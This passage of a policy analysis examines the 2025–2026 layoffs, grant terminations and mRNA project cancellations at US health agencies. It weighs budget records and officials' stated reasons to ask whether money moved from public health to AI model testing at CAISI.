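On March 27, 2025, HHS announced that it would shrink from 82,000 full-time employees to 62,000 and merge its 28 divisions into 15. About half of the 20,000 departures were to come from layoffs, and the rest from resignation offers, early retirements and other exits. HHS expected to save $1.8 billion a year. Kennedy linked the plan to "our new priorities in reversing the chronic disease epidemic" (quoted in Feller).

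The figure of 20,000 was a target, though many reports repeat it as a count of people who left. Reports of the planned mergers need the same caution. Feller writes that HHS reduced ASPR and placed it under CDC, and ordered BARDA to merge with ARPA-H. HHS did announce ASPR's move to CDC in March 2025, but ASPR still appears in its 2027 request as a separate agency that includes BARDA, and Congress continues to fund it that way.

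HHS's plan called for cutting about 2,400 jobs at CDC, less than a fifth of its workforce of roughly 13,000 and below the 25% reduction often reported. Layoff notices went out on April 1. Two days later, Kennedy acknowledged that HHS had cut some people by mistake and said he had expected to reinstate about 20%. In June, the department reinstated more than 450 CDC employees, many of them in its center for HIV, hepatitis, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis.

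Courts reversed some of the layoffs and allowed others:

- On July 1, 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island, Melissa DuBose, temporarily blocked layoffs at CDC and several other parts of HHS after a group of states sued.
- A week later, in a separate case about layoffs across the government, the Supreme Court let agencies go ahead with their plans while that lawsuit continued. HHS then completed the layoffs that DuBose's order did not cover.
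- In August DuBose clarified that her order protected only certain CDC offices, and the agency sent final termination notices to about 600 people elsewhere.

The White House also fired CDC's director, Susan Monarez, that month, after Kennedy moved to oust her. She had been in the job for only a month. Several senior officials resigned in protest, including Daniel Jernigan, who ran the center for emerging and animal-borne infections, and Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the center for immunization and respiratory diseases. Those two centers handle a large part of the federal response to a new outbreak.

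During the government shutdown in October 2025, HHS issued 1,300 layoff notices at CDC, then withdrew about 700 that it blamed on errors in its personnel data, leaving about 600. Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, then blocked layoffs made during the shutdown. The law that ended the shutdown on November 12 canceled layoffs issued since October 1, including those at CDC. Congress did not reverse the April layoffs by law.

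In February 2025, officials told first-year members of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which investigates outbreaks, to expect dismissal, but they dropped the plan within days. Feller writes that HHS terminated an entire class in mid-February, which shows how quickly reports of these layoffs can go out of date. Members received dismissal notices in October, and HHS withdrew them the next day. The program survived both times, although the two threats are unlikely to have helped it recruit. Losing a class of investigators would directly weaken the response to an attack.

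CDC's work abroad may have lost more. Feller cites personnel data obtained by *Science* showing that CDC lost at least 430 posts in global epidemiology and surveillance in the first quarter of 2025, mostly in the Division of Global Health Protection, which helps other countries detect outbreaks before they spread. The quarter ended the day before the April layoffs, so these posts may be separate from the ones cut in April, or may overlap with them if the dates are approximate. The figure also does not show how many of the posts CDC later restored.

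In March 2025 HHS moved to take back $11.4 billion in grants that Congress had approved during the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly for state and local health departments. Minnesota's department lost $226 million and funding for 170 positions, and some vaccine clinics closed. The administration argued that the pandemic was over. Minnesota, 22 other states and the District of Columbia sued, and Mary McElroy, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ordered HHS to keep paying them while the case went on. Her order did not cover states that had not sued.

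CDC's current size is therefore hard to work out from the announced layoffs. Faust writes that courts reversed many of the administration's sudden cuts but that some disputes are still undecided.

### Grants and departures at NIH

NIH's enacted budget hardly changed, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the agency terminated more than 1,800 grants between February and June 2025. The auditors concluded in August that NIH had unlawfully withheld money. Many of the terminated grants concerned subjects the administration opposed, such as diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy, and were unrelated to biodefense.

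In June 2025 Judge William Young, in Massachusetts, ruled many of NIH's grant terminations illegal, and NIH restored hundreds of grants. Counts of terminations that ignore the restored grants overstate the loss. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend part of Young's ruling. The majority held that researchers seeking their grant money probably have to sue in a different court that hears contract claims against the government. The Court left in place Young's decision against the policy guidance behind the terminations. It did not decide whether NIH had been right to cancel the grants.

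A smaller group of terminations affected pandemic research. In 2022 NIH had set up nine antiviral drug discovery centers with $577 million of pandemic relief money. The centers were looking for drugs that would work against whole families of viruses, because a new virus is likely to belong to a known family. In March 2025 HHS ended funding for the centers and other programs, including work on vaccines against multiple coronaviruses. Environmental Health News' *U.S. halts pandemic preparedness research despite virus threats beyond Covid* summarizes reporting that the researchers had made significant progress on drugs for viruses such as Ebola and Nipah.

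HHS said it ended the centers because the COVID-19 emergency was over. Pamela Bjorkman, a structural biologist at Caltech who worked on coronavirus vaccines, called that argument "absurd", since the research was also meant to prevent future pandemics. Congress did provide the money during an emergency, but the centers' purpose was broader than COVID-19. Ending them saved less than $577 million, because they had already spent much of it.

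The appropriations table shows little change partly because the antiviral centers and the state grants drew on one-time money from pandemic relief laws, outside the agencies' regular budgets. Losing that money does not change the annual figures for NIH and CDC.

Other losses involved research on dangerous pathogens more directly. In April 2025 NIH stopped experiments at its Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where scientists studied viruses such as Ebola at the highest containment level. Officials described this as a safety measure after problems with staff conduct, so it was not simply a budget cut. In June the agency ended a network of centers that studied emerging infections abroad, calling the research unsafe for Americans. Feller also reports that several university laboratories equipped for airborne pathogens had suspended work for lack of federal money.

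HHS's planned layoffs included about 1,200 jobs at NIH. HHS also put Jeanne Marrazzo, the director of NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), on leave in April 2025 and fired her in October, a few weeks after she filed a whistleblower complaint. NIAID has since changed its research priorities.

A level budget can also support fewer projects. NIH normally pays for a grant one year at a time, but in 2025 the administration had it pay for more grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for new projects. New funding opportunities have also become scarcer. ACOI's *HHS Spending Bill Clears Hurdle in House* (2026) reports that House appropriators adopted an amendment in June 2026 expressing concern about this, and that the money available through NIH's grant announcements was nearly 50% lower in fiscal year 2026 than in 2024. Those announcements cover only part of what NIH awards.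 Most of the money goes to grants already under way or to applications on topics that scientists choose themselves, so the drop does not mean that NIH's spending fell by half.

Senate appropriators responded with stricter instructions in the unfinished 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* would direct agencies to award grants on time and to report monthly on each continuing grant still unpaid more than 14 days after its renewal date. The instructions suggest that the senators no longer assume agencies will spend the money Congress approves.

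### BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects

An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that cause a person's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognize the virus. To target a new virus, a manufacturer mainly changes the instructions and keeps most of its production process. This makes the method attractive for biodefense, because natural pandemics and attacks give little warning of which vaccine people will need.

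BARDA had been paying Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine against H5 influenza, the type of bird flu spreading among American dairy cattle. It awarded the company $176 million in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025, shortly before Trump took office. The agreement covered late-stage development and gave the government the right to buy doses before a pandemic.

Moderna announced on May 28, 2025 that HHS had canceled the award, and released early trial results the same day. Three weeks after their second dose, 98% of about 300 healthy adults had antibodies at a level associated with protection. The trial did not test whether the vaccine prevented illness, which antibody levels predict only roughly. HHS spokesman Andrew Nixon argued that mRNA technology remained "under-tested" and that further investment was not scientifically or ethically justifiable. The Coalition for Epidemic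 Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, later agreed to support a late-stage trial, so development continued, but without BARDA's money or the American right to buy doses.

On August 5, HHS went further, announcing that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. Kennedy's stated reason was that "the data show these vaccines fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". He promised to move the money to vaccines that he said were safer and would keep working as viruses mutated.

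Only some of the 22 projects were canceled contracts. HHS ended agreements with Emory University and the company Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several others, and rejected or canceled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi before awarding any money. It let a few projects near completion continue. The $500 million therefore includes both current and possible projects, and researchers were already receiving only part of it.

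The list also included projects that BARDA shared with the Defense Department's office for chemical and biological defense. One involved Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch, which has a high-containment laboratory for viruses such as Ebola. Kennedy's argument about respiratory infections does not obviously apply to such work.

The evidence supports a narrower version of Kennedy's claim about respiratory viruses. Protection against catching COVID-19 declined within months of vaccination, especially once new variants appeared. Protection against severe illness and death, which is what a government most needs from a vaccine in a pandemic, lasted longer. In June 2025, Moderna reported that adults aged 50 and over who received its seasonal mRNA flu vaccine had about 27% fewer flu cases than those who received a standard one. Moderna ran the trial itself, but the trial directly tested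 the claim that mRNA vaccines do not work well enough against flu.

Scientists also objected to losing the speed of mRNA production. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he had not seen a more dangerous decision in public health in 50 years. Manufacturers still grow most flu vaccine in chicken eggs. Osterholm estimated that in a flu pandemic this method would take 18 months to supply about a quarter of the world, whereas mRNA might supply everyone within a year. His estimate assumes that factories and delivery systems would be ready.

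A week later, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the decision on different grounds, arguing in the *Washington Post* that mRNA vaccines were a poor choice for a public health emergency because they had failed to win public trust. Low trust is a problem because a vaccine does not protect people who refuse it. But it does not show that the vaccines are ineffective, and the government's own statements affect how much people trust them.

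Congress did not order the wind-down, and about six months after HHS announced it, lawmakers raised BARDA's annual budget by $35 million. BARDA can spend that money on other kinds of vaccine, so no one could tell from its total budget that the country has given up a major method of making vaccines quickly.

### Which losses weaken biodefense

Of the cuts, the loss of BARDA's mRNA projects and the antiviral centers most clearly weakens defense against a biological attack, because both were meant to shorten the time between identifying an unfamiliar virus and having a vaccine or treatment for it. The Fort Detrick shutdown has a similarly clear effect while it lasts.

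Having fewer people in disease surveillance would also weaken biodefense, but the size of the effect is harder to estimate. A state laboratory that loses money for COVID-19 testing may lose staff who would also have tested for anthrax, or capacity it no longer needed. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit focused on nuclear and biological dangers, told Feller that the United States was already less prepared for a biological attack. Most of the experts Feller interviewed agree with Yassif. But they were writing or speaking in 2025, before Congress passed the 2026 budget and reversed the October layoffs, so their staffing numbers are more outdated than their judgment about lost research.

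Many of the terminated NIH grants and eliminated CDC jobs concerned chronic disease, injuries or social research and had little to do with biodefense. Losing that work may have harmed people, but including it in the biodefense total would overstate the effect on outbreak response.

These records are evidence against the idea that a budget ceiling shared with AI testing caused the 2025 losses. The administration laid off staff and canceled projects that Congress had funded, and Congress then kept the regular budgets almost level. The BARDA decision also weakens the argument that officials gave up ordinary public health to concentrate on defense against biological weapons, since they cut part of that defense too. The House bill for 2027 comes closer to such a trade, because it would cut CDC funding by about $1 billion overall while adding money for countermeasures and outbreak readiness. But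 the added money would stay within HHS, and none of it is for testing AI models.

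## Whether money moved from public health to AI testing

CAISI's budget is far too small to explain the losses at US health agencies. For fiscal year 2026, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the center, about 0.1% of what it gave CDC. That money could still have come from public health, so it also matters where CAISI's funding came from and whether the center ever competed with the health agencies for the same money.

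### What CAISI costs

The 2026 figure is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes Congress's instructions accompanying the law, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. The center also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, estimates the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million by spreading the loan over 2025 and 2026.

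The president requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's budget office, shows CAISI growing from $11 million to $28 million. Both probably describe the same request, which adds $17 million for AI at NIST. About $16 million of that would expand CAISI and the rest would adjust the existing AI budget, but the budget office seems to have counted all of it toward CAISI.

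The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need up to $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. A minimal version that could still test new models for the most serious biological and cyber risks would cost $26 million, which the 2027 request would roughly cover. The institute calculated these figures from the staff and computing each task would take, after talking to organizations that do similar testing. Because the institute campaigns for a larger CAISI, its estimate is best read as the high end of what the center might cost.

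Congress has not settled on an amount for the federal AI security center. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill permits later funding but provides none. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center needed.

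The bills that would provide the money are also unfinished. The House version has $1.3 billion for NIST, including $275 million for local projects that members of Congress requested, according to Gates and Szakal. The Senate version has $1.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither source lists CAISI's share. In the meantime, the stopgap law keeps CAISI's funding at about its 2026 level.

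No published figure shows spending on biology alone. Gates and Szakal list chemical and biological threats among the subjects of CAISI's testing in 2027, alongside cybersecurity and Chinese models, but they don't divide the money between subjects. CAISI's spending on biology is probably well below its total budget, given how much of its published work concerns cyberattacks. That budget excludes classified testing at the Energy Department and Homeland Security, whose cost is unknown. The Institute for Progress expects such departments to share the work of developing biological tests, so some of the cost may never appear in CAISI's budget.

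### How the amounts compare

The table compares three possible CAISI budgets with the enacted 2026 budgets of CDC ($9.15 billion) and BARDA ($1.05 billion), the mRNA projects that BARDA wound down (nearly $500 million), and the state health grants that HHS tried to take back ($11.4 billion).

| Comparison | $10 million (2026 maximum) | $27 million (2027 request) | $84 million (Institute for Progress) |
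|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as a share of CDC's budget | 0.11% | 0.30% | 0.92% |
| CAISI as a share of BARDA's budget | 0.95% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Years of CAISI for the price of the mRNA projects | 50 | 19 | 6 |
| Years of CAISI for the price of the state grants | 1,140 | 422 | 136 |

The last two rows overstate what HHS saved. The mRNA total includes proposals that BARDA had not yet funded, and a court ordered HHS to keep paying many of the state grants. But even a tenth of the announced mRNA total would fund CAISI at the level of its 2026 appropriation for five years.

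Officials did not need to cut billions from public health to get $10 million for AI testing, which is good evidence that the cost of testing did not cause the cuts. It is much weaker evidence that no money moved, because a transfer the size of CAISI's appropriation would not be visible in CDC's total. Estimates of how much that total fell in 2026 range from $14.5 million to $230 million, a gap more than 20 times CAISI's appropriation. A transfer that small would have to be traced through its paperwork.

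### Whether a transfer left a record

Rules in both agencies' funding laws make a formal transfer hard to hide. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies funded by the Commerce-Justice-Science bill, including NIST, may not reduce a program listed in the bill's instructions or move its money without approval from the appropriations committees. They must also submit a spending plan within 45 days. On the health side, the Senate Appropriations Committee says a similar plan is a longstanding requirement and expects a detailed justification for any proposed transfer.

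CAISI's known money came from NIST's appropriation and the technology fund, neither of which belongs to HHS. The loan also predates the institute's conversion into CAISI. Kennedy said the mRNA funds would go to other vaccines. HHS may not have fully kept that promise, but his statement did not suggest a payment to the Commerce Department.

Resources could also move less formally. The Economy Act lets one agency buy services from another, and the Institute for Progress suggests that other departments could pay CAISI for tests or lend it employees. NIH belongs to the government's AI testing taskforce, so an NIH scientist could help design a biology test while NIH kept paying their salary. In a literal sense, this would move public health resources into AI testing, but NIST's appropriations tables would not show it because they cover only what Congress gives NIST directly.

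Such loans would probably amount to a few salaries. The Institute for Progress describes them as stopgaps that could not support even the minimal version of CAISI. They would also be a sign of cooperation between health and AI officials rather than evidence that a health program was closed to pay for an AI one.

### Why savings in the health bill stay there

CAISI and CDC get their money from different spending bills, and each bill has to stay within its allocation, or share of the planned total. When one program loses money, which others gain depends on those allocations.

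If the health subcommittee cuts $1 billion from CDC, as the House bill would, it can give the money to NIH or to schools, which are in the same bill, or leave it unallocated, but it cannot give it to NIST. For NIST to benefit, the full appropriations committee would have to lower the health allocation and raise the one for Commerce-Justice-Science. The Commerce-Justice-Science subcommittee would then have to give the extra money to NIST, rather than to the FBI, NASA or anything else in its bill, and direct it to CAISI.

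Neither chamber's 2027 plan lowers the health allocation while raising the other:

| Bill | 2026 enacted | 2027 House | 2027 Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-HHS-Education | $194.9 billion | $189.3 billion | $209.9 billion |
| Commerce-Justice-Science | $78.0 billion | $77.3 billion | $81.1 billion |

The House plan would reduce total funding in both the health bill and the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, which funds CAISI, while the Senate plan would increase both. The size of the health changes is uncertain because the figures for different years may not count exactly the same things. The Commerce, Justice, Science figures are firmer. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* puts the House reduction in that bill at $670 million.

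Senate appropriators released their version on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Their *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a balance between law enforcement, national security, economic development, science and space exploration. Disease control is not among the interests competing within the bill.

People who lobby for AI testing direct their requests the same way. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other groups, universities and companies asked the House for more NIST and CAISI funding. They wrote to the leaders of the full appropriations committee and its Commerce-Justice-Science subcommittee. They did not suggest taking the money from health, but lobbyists seldom say in such letters whose funding should be cut.

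### Where one limit still covers both

The two bills still draw on the same planned total, so AI testing and public health in principle compete for money. The health bill is also the largest part of non-defense discretionary spending, which makes it an obvious place to look for savings.

CAISI is too small to compete much with health programs for money. If its budget rose from $10 million to $84 million and every additional dollar came from the health bill, that bill's 2026 total would fall by about 0.04%. Defense is a much bigger competitor. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the president asked for 10% less in non-defense spending and 42% more for defense, which would bring defense to $1.5 trillion. That implies an increase of roughly $440 billion, over 5,000 times the highest estimate for CAISI. Part of the increase would come from outside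 the annual appropriations bills, so not all of it could have gone to health programs instead. Still, if health lost money to anything in that request, it was far more plausibly defense than AI testing. Britain openly made a similar trade in 2025, when it cut foreign aid to pay for defense.

The White House budget office reviews the NIST and CDC budget requests before Congress sees them, and its staff could also cut one to fund the other at that stage. Those discussions are private, so the published requests are the best available evidence of their outcome.

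The president's 2026 budget request would have halved CDC's budget, but it would also have given NIST $325 million less than in 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. That would have been a cut of about 28%. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calculates that the request would have reduced the whole Commerce-Justice-Science bill by 18.2%. If the White House had been taking money from CDC to build up the AI testing agency, it would have had little reason to cut NIST, that agency's parent, in the same budget.

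The cut to NIST is evidence against a general expansion of the agency, but it does not show that AI was treated like everything else, because an administration can cut an agency and still protect one program inside it. Lewis-Burke, a firm that advises universities on federal funding, found that the 2026 budget request largely spared AI and quantum research while reducing non-defense spending by nearly 23%.

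Congress rejected the NIST cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee reports a final total of $1.847 billion, up from $1.157 billion in 2025, with most of the increase going to local projects. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in the same year that Congress set aside money for CAISI.

### The trade-off inside NIST

The best case for a trade-off comes from the 2027 request for those laboratory programs. The president asked for $729.2 million, which is $114.7 million less than in 2026, while AI would gain $17 million. The House Science Committee's briefing shows who would lose:

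- Quantum research would fall by $28 million, to $62 million.
- Biotechnology and biomanufacturing would fall by $19 million, to $38 million.
- A program outside the laboratories that helps small manufacturers, worth $175 million a year, would end.

The programs share a budget set by the same officials, so if the total is fixed, more money for AI leaves less for the others. The request would also shift NIST's priorities from biology toward AI. Gates and Szakal list biotechnology among the investments that NIST would "protect", but biotechnology funding would fall by a third, compared with an average cut of about 14% across the laboratories.

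The request was mainly a plan to make NIST smaller, and the increase for AI accounts for only a small part of the cuts to other laboratory programs. If the laboratories as a whole lose $114.7 million and AI gains $17 million, the other programs lose $131.7 million. About 13% of that would go to AI, and the rest would leave the laboratory budget.

House appropriators accepted much of this plan. They kept the manufacturing program but provided $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the president requested. The Institute for Progress would go further. It argues that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account and could draw a meaningful share of CAISI's funding from it. That would leave less money for NIST's other scientists.

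None of this money is public health funding. NIST's biotechnology program develops measurements and standards, some of which may help companies make vaccines and drugs. It does not investigate outbreaks or stockpile medicines, and its $19 million reduction is separate from the cuts at HHS.

### AI within a shrinking research budget

The White House has favored AI in other research agencies too. Its 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 55% and concentrate the rest on AI, quantum research and a few other priorities, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised $5 billion for AI in science on the same day he told Congress to expect lower research funding overall. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific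 research* (Kovac, 2026).

Kratsios's plan comes closer to a direct transfer than anything in CAISI's budget, since it reserves existing research money for AI. But it pays for using AI in research, including datasets and facilities, not for testing models for dangerous abilities. Its $5 billion is 500 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation, so adding the two would wrongly make AI testing look like a major competitor for federal money.

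NSF does not fund medical research, so its losses affect public health only indirectly, through the basic science that later medical work draws on. If NIH is among the other agencies contributing to the $5 billion, some health research money will be reserved for AI, though scientists might well still spend it on studying diseases.

The 2026 request would have cut total federal research funding by $10.7 billion, or 6%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. NIH's budget, nearly all of which counts as research, would have fallen by $18.9 billion, though Congress rejected that cut. If both figures are right, research funding elsewhere in the government would have grown by several billion dollars on balance. The request also cut NSF and NASA deeply, so most of that growth was probably in defense. Health research was a low priority in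 the plan, but NIST's AI budget was too small to have absorbed more than a tiny fraction of the money NIH stood to lose.

### Biodefense spending across departments

Health and commerce budgets cover only part of federal spending on biological threats. The Defense Department, Homeland Security and other departments also have programs, and one might suspect that the administration cut public health to expand biodefense as a whole.

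The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, has tried to total the spending on these programs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reports that the council found spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year, and that the administration has proposed further cuts. The figures probably come from the council's Biodefense Budget Breakdown, which *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (Regan, 2023) describes as a guide to total biodefense investment in the federal budget.

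The Inquirer gives no dollar amounts and does not explain how the council decided what to include. That choice could greatly affect the result. An NIH grant for coronavirus research, for example, might count as biodefense or as ordinary medical research. It also matters whether the council counted the money Congress approved or the money agencies spent. A count of approved money would miss most of the 2025 cuts at HHS and understate the decline. The council complains that reorganizations have made the budget harder to follow.

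With those reservations, the shrinking biodefense total is evidence that the government was not moving money from general public health into biodefense, since such a move should have made the total grow. It is weaker evidence about AI testing, because CAISI's budget is too small to change the trend even if the council included all of it.

Together, the accounts are strong evidence against any sizable direct transfer from public health to AI testing, although they could miss a few borrowed staff. The programs share a spending ceiling, but only within science agencies, mainly NIST, did AI visibly gain while other programs lost. That tradeoff could explain a slightly smaller quantum laboratory, but not the cuts at CDC or BARDA.

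## The reasons officials gave for each decision

AI testing and the health cuts could still share a rationale, even though no sizable sum moved between them. In speeches, press releases and articles from 2025 and early 2026, officials defending each decision expressed the fear that people will create dangerous pathogens. Most of their other reasons differ, and some conflict.

### Why the administration kept testing AI models

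The White House argued for AI-biology testing in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In a biosecurity section of less than a page, officials predicted that AI would help cure new diseases but warned that it could also give "malicious actors" new ways to make harmful pathogens.

They mainly proposed to keep attackers from getting materials. Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that use synthesis screening, and the government would enforce the rule instead of relying on voluntary assurances. Suppliers would also share data about suspicious customers. As Hopkins explains, an attacker could otherwise split a dangerous sequence into fragments and order them from different companies, none of which would see the whole sequence. The section ends with the call for model evaluations that expanded CAISI's role.

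Elsewhere in the plan, officials argued for testing American models in particular, partly as a way to learn about rivals. They said that because American developers lead the field, the dangers in American models are likely to show what foreign adversaries will soon have.

The passages on biosecurity and model testing name the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, but no health agency. CDC or NIH could still take part, since CAISI is to work with any agency that has relevant expertise. But both passages deal only with preventing an attack, not with detecting an outbreak or treating its victims, and neither mentions the layoffs HHS had announced four months earlier.

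Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given different reasons in June, when he turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The center would still test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick describing the center as a place people would go voluntarily for analysis and standards.

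In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop using those standards to limit innovators. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the old institute's core mission had continued under a new name. CAISI's later work supports MacKenzie's view, since it kept testing models for biological and cyber risks. Lutnick's complaint about regulation therefore explains the new name better than it explains the work.

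### Trump's proposal to the United Nations

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas" and said many countries were continuing "extremely risky research into bio weapons and man-made pathogens", The Washington Times (2025) reported. He promised that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, using an AI verification system. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this was the only subject in the speech on which he asked other countries to cooperate.

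The proposal would use AI to check whether countries obey a treaty, which is a different task from testing whether AI models could help an attacker. This would be very hard, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon and an inspector cannot easily tell a legitimate laboratory from a covert program, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. The experts in the article disagree about how useful AI would be, but none expects it to solve this problem alone. Fluegel still saw an opening, because the United States had resisted verification since rejecting a draft system in 2001.

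The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a specialist's commentary, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of the speech on the subject and gave little detail. According to Fluegel, the administration had taken no further action by early December 2025. The speech is therefore better evidence of how Trump explains the pandemic than of a biodefense policy.

### Efficiency and chronic disease at HHS

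HHS cited mainly cost and chronic disease as reasons for its March 2025 reorganization. In its announcement, it promised to merge redundant units and to fight chronic illness through wholesome food, clean water and the removal of environmental toxins. In a fact sheet released the same day, HHS (2025) said that its budget had grown by 38% and its staff by 17% under Biden.

Those growth figures are weak evidence that CDC or NIH had too many employees. Most HHS spending goes to Medicare and Medicaid, which the department promised to leave intact. The yearly savings HHS expected equal about 1.5% of what Congress gave the department for 2026.

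Cutting waste and changing priorities are also different reasons for a layoff. Closing a unit that duplicates another should leave the department's work unchanged, but a new focus on chronic disease means doing less of something else. Kennedy promised that HHS would do "a lot more" for less money and did not say what it would give up. HHS did not openly say it would do less on infectious disease, and it presented its plan to move ASPR into CDC as a way of strengthening CDC's "core mission to protect Americans from health threats". HHS did not mention AI or biological weapons in the announcement.

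### The NIH leaders' case against pandemic preparedness

NIH's leaders were more direct about what they wanted to stop. In November 2025, director Jay Bhattacharya and his principal deputy, Matthew Memoli, published an essay in City Journal, a magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. They argued that the established approach to pandemic preparedness had failed against COVID-19 and might have caused the pandemic.

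They called this approach a "playbook" with three steps. Scientists collect viruses from wild animals in remote places and take them to laboratories, often in large cities. They then test whether each virus can infect human cells, and sometimes alter it to make that more likely, which is one kind of gain-of-function research. Finally, governments pay companies to develop and stockpile vaccines and drugs against the viruses that look most dangerous.

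Bhattacharya and Memoli objected to every step of collecting viruses and developing vaccines and drugs against them in advance. They argued that someone collecting a virus might catch it and start an outbreak that would otherwise never have happened. They also warned that a laboratory might leak the virus, and that safety standards vary between countries. They thought the vaccines and drugs would probably not work, because evolution is hard to predict and the virus that eventually spreads will differ from the ones scientists collected. They added that no one can test whether a vaccine protects people from a disease that does not yet exist.

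They also argued that stockpiles give a false sense of security and strengthen officials who want lockdowns and mandates. They accused scientists in the field of an "extreme conflict of interest", on the grounds that researchers whose funding depends on new threats have a reason to exaggerate them.

Instead, they wanted NIH to study pathogens that already make people ill, "without speculating about hypothetical risks", and public health agencies to encourage people to become healthier. They cited Sweden, which they said had the world's lowest age-adjusted rate of excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) from March 2020 to December 2024. They attributed this partly to Swedes' good metabolic health and blamed chronic disease for the high American death rate.

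In *How Prepared Are We for a Public-Health Emergency?*, Khullar summarizes the essay as a call to largely stop looking for new pathogens, assessing their risk to people, and developing vaccines and drugs against them. By February 2026 Bhattacharya was also acting director of CDC, so his views on preparedness mattered beyond NIH.

### NIAID's new priorities

For decades NIAID had divided its research into HIV, biodefense and pandemic preparedness, and everything else. In January 2026, *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases* replaced these areas with two: the infectious diseases that most affect Americans now, and immunology, including allergies and autoimmune disease. Jeffery Taubenberger, then NIAID's acting director, wrote it with his senior adviser, John Powers, and Bhattacharya.

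Their article is more moderate than the essay. They credited NIAID with major advances against HIV and promised to continue that work. They accepted that the country must prepare for future outbreaks, but argued that the best way was to improve the treatment of common infections, including with better flu vaccines. They faulted NIAID for failing to prevent the pandemic or to spare Americans one of the developed world's highest rates of excess deaths, but did not accuse it of causing the pandemic. They also said that allergies and autoimmune disorders were becoming more common and that many Americans had lost trust in NIH. Under Trump's May 2025 order on dangerous research, the institute would exclude projects that could threaten whole populations.

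Staff were soon told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from NIAID's web pages, according to emails obtained by the journal *Nature*. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, a reprint of *Nature*'s February report, estimates that about a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supported work on emerging infections and biodefense. This work included monitoring dangerous pathogens and developing treatments for radiation and chemical exposure. Anonymous employees told *Nature* that Memoli had also ordered a review of grants in these areas. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* notes that *Nature* did not name the person who sent the emails.

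Deleting the words from the website did not cancel any research, and it is unclear how much of the $2.2 billion NIAID has moved since then. The institute has released a new strategic plan, and Powers became its permanent director in November 2026. NIH's *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026) lists an annual budget of $6.56 billion, almost the same as before, and still describes NIAID as having a unique role in responding to emerging threats. Because NIAID has kept its budget, it can spend money taken from biodefense on its other research on infections and the immune system, and none of these plans involves AI testing.

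Some patient groups welcomed the change. *NIAID's new research vision reflects an important shift* (Golant, 2026), written for the Food Allergy Fund, argues that federal research had long treated allergic and autoimmune diseases as secondary. Infectious disease specialists were more worried. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Nature* that few other American agencies have the money or facilities to support basic research on biodefense and pandemics. If she is right, other agencies could not easily take over the research NIAID drops.

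### Whether earlier research helped against COVID-19

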